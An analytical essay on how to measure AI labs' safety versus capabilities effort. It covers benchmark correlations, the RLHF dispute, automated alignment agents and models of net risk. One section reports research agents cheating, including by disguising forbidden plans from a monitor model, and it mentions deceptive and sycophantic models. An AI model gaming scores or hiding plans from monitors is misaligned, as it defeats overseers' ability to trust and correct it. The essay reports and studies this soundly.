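In its 2023 statement, OpenAI supported the phrase "false dichotomy" by saying that safety and capabilities are "correlated in many ways", which is a much weaker claim. Height and weight are correlated, but a doctor can still measure both. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the correlation is in AI models, but even a strong one would not by itself prevent a lab from distinguishing its safety work from its capabilities work.

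OpenAI's wish for a higher ratio of safety progress to capability progress also assumes that someone can tell the two apart. The company could reply that the ratio compares results rather than effort, since one training run might produce both kinds of result and separate tests could then measure each. This reply is fair and fits what happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Differential progress can therefore make sense even where nobody can divide the effort behind it.

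Pachocki also assumes that safety and capabilities can progress at different speeds. He worries that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general intelligence. OpenAI has written that it wants to learn how to optimise safety and capability "under a unified objective", which suggests that it doesn't yet know how.

The labs also separate the two when they decide how to use their staff and computers. OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it made its research environments more secure and expanded its monitoring.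 Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described this as shifting resources towards safety. Managers could hardly do that without some idea of which resources served safety and which served capabilities.

Brockman said that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing the company. He gave no figure for the share of Astra's computing power that goes into safety and alignment, saying only that it was "so much of the compute".

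A lab has an interest in saying that the work cannot be separated, because if every team works on safety, nobody can show that the lab does too little of it. This is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false, and some of the labs' examples are specific and convincing. But if safety and capabilities work are inseparable, a lab that expands its safety team also speeds up capabilities, and if it takes credit for the safety work, it should also accept some blame for the faster capabilities progress.

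Joseph has a different reason for caring little about the share. He thinks people concerned with safety pay too much attention to inputs, such as the number of staff or chips, when what will matter is what researchers found and how well it worked. He may well be right, but his argument is about whether the share is worth knowing and doesn't show that a lab can't estimate it.

A lab that cannot divide its joint work into safety and capabilities could still publish two figures for its safety share, one that counts all of the joint work as safety and one that counts none of it. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research computing power is already close to the lower one. Publishing an upper figure too would show how much the share depends on how joint work is counted.

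### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Anthropic itself has to decide what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities research under the 14-day wait it introduced in November 2026. During the wait, which applies to each new model that advances the frontier, the company can use the model for safety and security work but not for research aimed at developing future models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities and then uses those gains to improve itself further.

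The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, but that even a short one would stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Earlier that month, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

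On the first of those 14 days, someone at Anthropic has to decide what the new model may do. Searching the company's network for security holes is clearly allowed, and speeding up the code for the next pre-training run is clearly not. But suppose a researcher wants the model to write practice tasks that will teach its successor to stay within its permissions. The aim is safety, but the work also helps develop a future model, and a better-behaved agent is a better product. Anthropic will have to settle such cases, which seems inconsistent with the idea that nobody can separate the two kinds of work.

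The labs' defenders can reasonably reply that a rough line may be good enough for a rule but useless for measurement. Many countries let people vote at 18, although nobody thinks people suddenly gain good judgement at that age. The rule works because officials can apply it easily. But the number of people over 18 would be a very poor estimate of how many people have good judgement.

Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic can also bar every doubtful task, much as Westover and Sheffield recommend, and the main downside is that some useful safety work has to wait two weeks. Doubtful work is a bigger problem for measuring the share of effort spent on safety, because counting all of it as safety or all of it as capabilities can badly distort the share.

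How serious this problem is depends on how much of the work is hard to classify. If it were 5% of a lab's research, the share would be uncertain by only five percentage points. If it were 40%, people could learn almost nothing from the share. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer, but the rule could help them find out. Anthropic could record the tasks it finds hard to classify, and METR, which is already assessing the company's safety practices, could report how common they are.

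### Which work is joint?

A useful way to classify a piece of work is by what it changes directly, before anyone puts the result to further use. By this test, larger pre-training runs, longer contexts, cheaper inference and training a model to be better at mathematics are all clearly capabilities work. Safety researchers may benefit from all of these, as they did from long contexts, but only through further work of their own.

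Security, safeguards and honeypot tests are clearly safety work. The study of long-prompt jailbreaks is also safety work, even though it needed a capable model. So is most interpretability research, although its results can end up in products. Joseph described a pattern inside a Claude model that was connected with faulty or vulnerable code. When researchers changed the pattern, the model stopped writing the vulnerability. Finding such a pattern is safety research, but using it to make Claude a better programmer would be joint safety and capabilities work.

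RLHF is joint work, and so is Constitutional AI when a lab uses it to make a model both helpful and harmless. Training an agent to report honestly on what it has done, or to stop gaming its tests, is also joint work. Repairing GPT-6.1 Astra would be joint work too, because if OpenAI trains it to ask before using an outside tool, the training will make it both less dangerous and easier to sell.

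## What do experiments show about safety work that also raises capabilities?

Experiments can sometimes show whether work classified as joint helped safety more than capabilities, which the classification alone doesn't show. Researchers have tested individual training methods for side effects, compared the scores of dozens of finished models, and recently had AI agents do safety research. The dispute over RLHF is harder to settle by experiment because RLHF's largest side effect may have been on investors.

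### Testing a method for side effects

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure how a new method affects both safety and capabilities, and suggested tests for each. A researcher might measure safety by how well a model withstands attacks, and capabilities by its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, or its score in Atari video games.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of honesty and 70 on a test of general ability. One method raises its honesty to 75 and leaves its ability at 70, while a second raises honesty to 75 and ability to 80. A paper that reported only honesty would make the two methods look equally good. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the first method because its effect on safety is clearer. The second might leave the model no more honest than any other model that scores 80 on ability.

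Their own example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice that an input is unlike its training data. More accurate ImageNet models were generally better at this, so a method that only raised accuracy made a model no safer than they would have expected by default. But they also found that researchers could improve anomaly detection without changing accuracy much, and they want safety teams to do this kind of work.

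The same approach can split a vague goal into parts. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty. Accuracy is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

They also considered the argument, which the labs still make, that some safety problems need stronger models. They replied that researchers already had plenty of neglected problems to work on and could leave raising capabilities to the rest of the field.

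### Comparing dozens of models

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika took part in a much larger study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to measure safety. If models do better on a safety benchmark merely because they are more capable, a lab can train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, even if no one means to mislead.

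They began by giving each of 26 chat models a single score for general capability. They collected the models' results on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medical questions and common sense among other things, and rescaled the results so that each benchmark had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. In symbols, if *B* is the table of rescaled results and PC₁ the list of weights, then:

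capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. When needed, they reversed a benchmark's scale so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They also repeated the analysis for 21 of the models using estimates of training computing power in place of capabilities scores, and mostly got similar results.

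For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with them is hard to tell apart from another capabilities benchmark. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
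| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Coping with older kinds of tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Avoiding bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
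| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. The high figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena support Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier suspicion that training a model to please users largely means making it smarter. If a lab counted such work as safety, its safety share would rise, even though bigger models would have scored higher on the same tests anyway.

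The negative figures matter just as much, because they mean safety got worse as models became more capable. More capable models were more prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The weapons result is less surprising, because a model that knows more biology can answer more questions about dangerous biology, so a high capability score almost guarantees a poor score on this test.

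The name of a research area did not reliably predict the result. Models that knew more about ethics did not behave more ethically in the text games. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has one set of questions that lack the information needed for an answer and another that supplies it. Scores on the first set had a −37.3% correlation with capabilities, while scores on the second, which largely tests reading comprehension, had a 76.8% correlation. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported results on the second set as a measure of safety.

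Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capabilities. They want benchmark designers to look for aspects of safety that don't improve automatically, and labs to claim a safety improvement only when they have made differential progress. They also suggest that safety researchers leave alone problems that larger models will solve anyway. This last suggestion is riskier, because a problem might shrink with scale and still be serious when a lab releases a dangerous model. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it could be 100% even if the weakest model passed 10% of a safety test and the strongest passed only 30%.

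The study's models are now old. They included the chat models Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which date from the spring of 2024, before labs sold agents that could work on their own for hours. Labs have since changed their training, which may have changed any of these correlations, and Ren and colleagues called for regular reassessment for this reason. It would be a mistake to quote 81.2% or −66.8% as a fact about the models of late 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable and more deceptive than its predecessor, which fits the negative results, but this is a comparison of only two models.

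### What a correlation between models cannot show

Even an up-to-date correlation would only compare finished models, so it would not measure the effect of any particular safety method. To measure that, researchers need to train the same model with and without the method and test both versions.

A high correlation between capability and safety scores may have several causes. For example, the labs with the most computing power may also have the most safety researchers, whose work might partly explain their models' high safety scores. Ren and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation for TruthfulQA. When they tested 27 base models, which had not yet been through the training that turns a model into a chatbot, the correlation was still 69.7%. So general capability probably explains most of that result. But a test can track capability across the industry and still record a real improvement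 when one team changes one model.

Calibration is an example. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is the sum of two terms. One is the calibration error, and the other shrinks as the model's answers become more reliable. If a model is right with probability *p* and always reports exactly that confidence, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*). A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so the second model seems far better calibrated, although both are perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Yet Ren and colleagues accept that the score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, whose accuracy stays about the same.

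Low correlations need similar care. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues say that a low figure doesn't make a benchmark good. The sample is also small, at 26 models, so a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to above 60%. Many of the models came from the same few families, which adds to the uncertainty. The strongest results, such as those for weapons knowledge, are in much less doubt.

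### The dispute over RLHF

Some side effects don't appear in a model's scores. RLHF is the main example, because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT changed how much companies were willing to invest in AI.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI for several years because he thought it would help with alignment, a decision he defended in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). When he began, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work, partly so that researchers could move on to studying how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, need the same methods. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question that would otherwise be too hard.

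Christiano did not claim that RLHF solves alignment. It trains a model to avoid actions that look bad to the people rating it, but some bad actions look fine. He thought this limitation made RLHF useful for research, since it gave people realistic examples of models that mislead their overseers. He also wrote that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment work, and that researchers should have to explain which important failure they expect to fix.

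Christiano's critics were more concerned about the effect on the AI industry. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had such an effect because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

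Part of this disagreement was about total investment. The critic was thinking of all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had increased it by 2–5%. They then tried to estimate how much the extra money had sped up AGI. Christiano guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected an unusually large part of the extra money to go directly towards AGI. He also worried that a race between two such large companies would make regulation harder.

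These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of the effect. If it accounts for half, the critic's figure falls to four to eight weeks. Christiano thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same result with supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good conversations, so on his view RLHF made very little difference to the date. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

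The participants found some evidence about whether supervised learning would have been good enough. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 with supervised training and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. A few months after ChatGPT, Microsoft released a chatbot for Bing, which became known as Sydney. Sydney treated users so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable", and he believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF mattered a great deal commercially. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about the training, and the comparison between the two OpenAI models may not be a fair one, since OpenAI may have trained them on different data.

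If the critic was right about Sydney, RLHF improved both safety and sales by stopping a chatbot from abusing its users. A test of general capability would not have detected most of this effect, because a rude model can be as good at mathematics as a polite one. The capability tests that Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested would therefore have made RLHF look better than its critics think it deserves.

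Another critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Someone who appears to be Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently does make a difference, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, because by the critic's reasoning, no safety research with a commercial use could be worthwhile, however much good it did.

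In a separate forum discussion, a commenter who was almost certainly Christiano estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to whether their work also raised capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Someone who replied to him referred to his early work on human feedback, which is how he can be identified. He reasoned that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because they would get in one another's way and because computing power matters so much. He expected safety researchers to add less, since they aren't trying to speed up progress.

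He called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn, and RLHF may be such a case. The estimate is an average, and one unusually useful idea could have a larger effect than thousands of ordinary projects. It also covers only accidental side effects, so it leaves out deliberate capabilities work by people worried about safety. The same commenter thought this work had sped up AI more than the accidental effects had, above all by helping OpenAI train GPT-3. Others in these discussions would add the help such people gave in founding the labs, which the estimate also omits.

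He also objected to judging research by its ratio of safety to capabilities, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had suggested. Consider a project that produces 1 unit of safety progress and no capabilities, and another that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The ratio favours the first project. He preferred to subtract the harm from the benefit:

value = safety progress − *X* × acceleration of AI

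Here *X* is the harm from a unit of acceleration divided by the benefit from a unit of safety. If the acceleration equals the capabilities progress, the first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − *X*, so the second is better if *X* is less than 9. People who disagree about RLHF often disagree about *X*, which no benchmark can measure.

### Capable models as safety researchers

Progress in capabilities can also produce safety research. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In a second experiment, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner turned to more familiar safety problems. They used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (*Automated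 Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

For each problem, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submitted the code to a monitor, which was also a Claude model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could read and build on it. The rules barred agents from using benchmark data or copying good behaviour from a stronger model.

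The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 would close half of the gap. For each problem, the researchers combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these fractions. This mean is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent could not win by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

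According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always did better than no treatment in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. Because the researchers tested the same models before and after training, these results are much better evidence of what a method does than a correlation between models.

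The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and gave each up to eight hours to write a proposal. The proposals covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers never saw results and could not revise their ideas, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. For both reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, but as a sign that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine.

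Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it was. In a chart caption, Anthropic compares the 85% of the deception gap that the agents closed with 20% for human researchers, but the 20% is the average for six people's ideas. Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, which suggests that idea closed roughly two thirds of the gap at the first attempt.

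In a further test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, the agent was trying to do well on the same kind of audit that produced the score. That audit covered only the ten problems, and a released model has to behave well in many situations outside the test.

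Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but they warn that an agent more determined to get a high score might hide its cheating better.

These agents worked on problems that a benchmark can score, but much alignment research can't be scored that way. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents doing that research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A lab might then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't, even if no agent was trying to sabotage the research.

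The experiment is also an incomplete test of differential progress. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but they had no rule against methods that made it better. That makes sense for a company that wants its model to remain useful after safety training. But Hendrycks and Mazeika were worried about safety work that raises capabilities, and to measure that effect, Chen and colleagues would also need to report how much each method raised them.

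The agents themselves may do more to raise capabilities than the methods they found. Little in the set-up is specific to safety apart from the benchmarks, so a lab could presumably tell the same agents to raise scores on a mathematics test. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to be harder for agents to improve. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some serious failures may appear only after an AI agent has been working for days. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

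## How can a lab with a larger safety share do more harm?

A lab's net effect on risk depends not only on its safety share but also on its size, how far it pushes the field beyond what competitors would have built anyway, and how useful its safety research is. A large lab that speeds up the whole field and does less useful safety research can add more risk than a competitor with a much smaller safety share.

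### A formula for the net effect

The following formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose a lab's total effort is *E* and its safety share is *s*, so that it spends *sE* on safety work and (1 − *s*)*E* on capabilities work. Then:

change in risk = *k* · *c* · (1 − *s*) · *E* − *a* · *q* · *s* · *E*

The term before the minus sign is the risk the lab adds, where *c* is the fraction of its capabilities work that nobody else would have done and *k* is the risk each unit of this extra work adds. The term after the minus sign is the risk the lab removes, where *q* is the fraction of its safety work that is useful and that somebody uses, and *a* is the risk each unit of this useful work removes. A positive result means the lab increases risk overall.

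The value of *c* depends on what would have happened without the lab. It is close to 0 for a lab that releases a model a week before a competitor releases an equally good one, and close to 1 for a lab that discovers a training method years before anyone else would have. A lab can also do harm by provoking competitors into working faster, as critics of ChatGPT's release think OpenAI did. The formula has no separate term for this, so *k* would have to be higher for such a lab.

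The lab has no net effect when the risk it adds equals the risk it removes, or *kc*(1 − *s*) = *aqs*. Solving for *s* gives the break-even share:

break-even share = *kc* / (*kc* + *aq*)

A lab lowers risk if its safety share is above its break-even share, and raises risk if it is below. *E* cancels out, so a lab's size doesn't affect its break-even share, but it does affect how much good or harm the lab does.

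### Three made-up labs

Suppose *k* is 1 and *a* is 4, so a unit of useful safety work removes four times as much risk as a unit of extra capabilities work adds. Three labs might then compare as follows.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (*E*) | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Safety share (*s*) | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Capabilities work that others would not have done (*c*) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
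| Safety work that is useful and used (*q*) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Risk added | 28.5 | 240 | 9 |
| Risk removed | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Net effect on risk | +8.5 | +40 | −11 |
| Break-even share | about 7% | about 23% | about 5% |

B has the largest safety share and the worst effect. It does 40 times as much safety work as A, but three quarters of that work is useless, and it does over eight times as much capabilities work as A. B could break even by raising its safety share from 20% to about 23%, or by keeping the share at 20% and raising the useful part of its safety work from 25% to 30%.

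B's size matters too. If B were as small as A but otherwise unchanged, its net effect would be +4, which is better than A's. B therefore compares better than A on harm per employee but worse on total harm.

C lowers risk even though half of its safety work is wasted, because it adds very little to what other developers would have done. But if its *c* were 0.3 instead of 0.1, its net effect would be +7, so it would raise risk. Mistakenly estimating *c* as 0.1 would then make a harmful lab look helpful, and people disagree widely about *c* for real labs such as Anthropic.

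In this formula, a lab that moves effort from capabilities to safety always improves its net effect if nothing else changes. But labs often grow at the same time. Suppose A triples in size and raises its safety share from 5% to 6%. Its safety work more than triples, but its net effect worsens from +8.5 to +12.6 because its safety share is still below break-even.

### Equal spending, unequal safety

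Two labs can spend the same amount on safety and get very different results, partly because they choose safety measures for different reasons. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes a developer's safety budget, which is how much usefulness it will give up to make its AI safer, from its safety technology, which determines how much safety it gets in return.

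A developer that wants to reduce risk will choose the measures that reduce it most for the effort involved, but one under pressure from others has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them with the least effort. Redwood Research says this pressure could come from employees with poorly considered opinions, outside assessors who have to persuade a particular audience, or regulators who require specific measures. Some of the effort may then go into "safety theater" or unrelated problems. For example, one lab might spend $50 million on protecting its model weights while another spends the same amount on a long report about a danger that its model is too weak to pose.

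Public pressure could therefore increase B's safety share without making its safety work more useful. Suppose B hires people to do 50 more units of useless safety work. Its share rises from 20% to about 24%, and its net effect stays at +40. If B instead moves 50 units of existing effort from capabilities to the same useless safety work, its net effect improves to +25, because the people who moved are no longer building stronger models.

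### Joint work

The formula requires a single value for *s*, but a lab with a lot of joint work doesn't have one. Suppose a lab does 5 units of pure safety work, 25 of joint work and 70 of pure capabilities work. It can honestly report a safety share of 5% or 30%, depending on whether it counts the joint work as safety.

Suppose that joint work does half as much for capabilities as pure capabilities work and half as much for safety as pure safety work. If *k* and *a* are still 1 and 4, *c* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5, the lab adds about 25 units of risk and removes 35, for a net effect of about −10. This effect is the same whether the lab reports a safety share of 5% or 30%. But putting the reported share into the formula gives +18.5 for 5% and −39 for 30%. The first result wrongly shows the lab increasing risk, and the second makes the lab look almost four times as beneficial as it is.

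The assumption that joint work does half as much for each purpose is also a guess, and the true figure would vary by method.

### Diminishing returns

Under the formula, the thousandth safety researcher is as useful as the first, which is unlikely. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing labs, Gan (2026) assumes that half of a lab's learning about safety needs no computing power of its own, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. On these assumptions, a lab that raises its share from 5% to 20% learns 1.5 times as fast, rather than four times. Of two otherwise identical labs, the one with the larger share would still be safer, but by much less than the shares suggest.

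A more serious problem arises if stronger models are harder to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow for this by making safety depend on both safety spending and the performance of the system:

safety = *A* · (safety computing)^α · (performance)^(−θ)

performance = *B* · (capabilities computing)^β

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids a disaster, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with the computing power spent on each. A high θ means that better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. If a lab increases both kinds of computing by the same factor, its safety share stays the same, but its systems become safer only if α is greater than θβ.

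Suppose that α and β are both ½, θ is 2, and a lab with a safety share of 10% has a 10% chance of a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding one. The lab then uses four times as much computing power for capabilities and nine times as much for safety, which doubles its safety share to 20%. The extra safety work multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9, but the higher performance divides them by 4, so they fall from 9 to 6.75. The chance of a disaster rises to about 13%. To keep it at 10%, the lab would have needed a safety share of about 31%.

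Nobody knows what θ is for frontier AI, and it may well differ between products. Jensen and colleagues point out that it could be low, or even negative, where only safe systems perform well commercially. Few people would buy a self-driving car that usually drove very well but sometimes crashed into walls. The same may be true of an AI agent that misreports its work. In such cases, a lab could grow without making its systems more dangerous.

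### Safeguards that have to reach a threshold

Some safeguards are of little use until they are nearly complete. Suppose a filter blocks half of all requests for help with a biological weapon, and a determined user makes ten different attempts. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of getting through, the user has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance falls to about 10% if the filter blocks 99% of requests, and to 0.1% if it blocks 99.99%. Building the 50% filter may take years and remove almost none of the risk from this user.

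With such safeguards, the total amount of safety work matters more than the share. If an adequate filter takes 30 units of work, a lab that spends 20% of its 100 units on it will fail with 20, while a lab that spends 5% of its 1,000 units will succeed with 50. In this case the formula underestimates the safety work of large labs. It also overestimates what several small safety teams achieve if each builds only half a filter.

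A threshold can also apply to the whole field. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safe level of capability that rises steadily as people learn more about safety. If the more advanced firm goes past that level, both firms risk disaster, and the risk grows the further past it that firm goes. Under these assumptions, a lab that led the field past the safe level would be dangerous even with a large safety share, while a lab that stayed below it could be harmless with a tiny one.

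### When safety makes people less careful

Drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes. This is an example of *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. Economists also call it the Peltzman effect, after a 1975 study which argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Similarly, a lab with better safeguards might feel able to release a more capable model. *Notes on risk compensation* gives RLHF as a possible case, because it makes models more reliable and so may have made some labs comfortable releasing stronger ones.

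The post also contains a simple model with one lab. Call the amount of safety work *S* and the capability of the AI *C*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets a benefit of *C* + *w*, where *w* is how much better the lab considers a world without advanced AI than a catastrophe. Its expected benefit is therefore:

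e^(−*C*/*S*) · (*C* + *w*)

The lab does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *w*, as long as *S* is larger than *w*. If *w* is 0, *C* equals *S*, so the lab offsets every improvement in safety by building something more capable. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then e^(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does.

If *w* is positive, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose *w* is 5. With 10 units of safety work, the lab chooses a capability of 5, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 61%. With 20 units, it chooses a capability of 15, and the chance falls to about 47%. The lab's choice is rational, because it accepts more danger in return for a much larger benefit. But the danger also falls on other people, who may not share the lab's view of the benefit.

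These results depend on the specific formula for survival and on the assumption that the lab can keep increasing capability for as long as it wants. The post's author doesn't claim to know whether risk compensation is a large effect in AI. One reader replied that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that labs would build much more capable systems if they weren't worried about safety. A lab that is already advancing as fast as it can couldn't respond to better safety by speeding up. The reader saw little such restraint among AI developers. The author mostly agreed but thought this could well change as the systems became more dangerous.

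OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. If better alignment training had fixed Astra in September, OpenAI would presumably have released it in October as planned. The released model would have been safer than the version OpenAI held back but more capable than what the public had before, so risk could have risen or fallen.

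The same reader also defended safety research because much of it, including tests for dangerous behaviour, helps people agree on how large the risks are. This matters because the developer most likely to cause a disaster may be the one that underestimates the danger and goes ahead when everyone else has stopped. Research that corrects this developer's view reduces risk by making the developer more cautious, which is the opposite of risk compensation. Another commenter warned that people can overestimate how much a project has reduced risk. Safetywashing could do harm in this way, by encouraging a lab to take risks that its safeguards can't handle.

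### Racing against competitors

Competition gives labs another reason to use safety gains to build more capable systems. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always lead to safer systems. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, describes how they might not. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. Each company can then build the same product more safely, or a stronger product at the old level of risk. If they all choose the stronger product to keep up with one another, the systems they release may be as dangerous as before.

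This effect has a limit. At some level of performance, further improvement becomes too expensive, and a company that cares little about safety may already be there. Any safety improvement then lowers risk, because the company can't easily convert it into performance. A more careful company has deliberately stayed below that level, so it can still use safety improvements to raise performance. Safety research may therefore help most clearly at reckless companies, if they can be persuaded to use it, because careful companies lose part of the benefit by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement could raise total risk in this model, but considers that highly unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions.

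*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition reduces safety even without any breakthrough. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score wins, so a team can improve its chances of winning by being less careful. The winner then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

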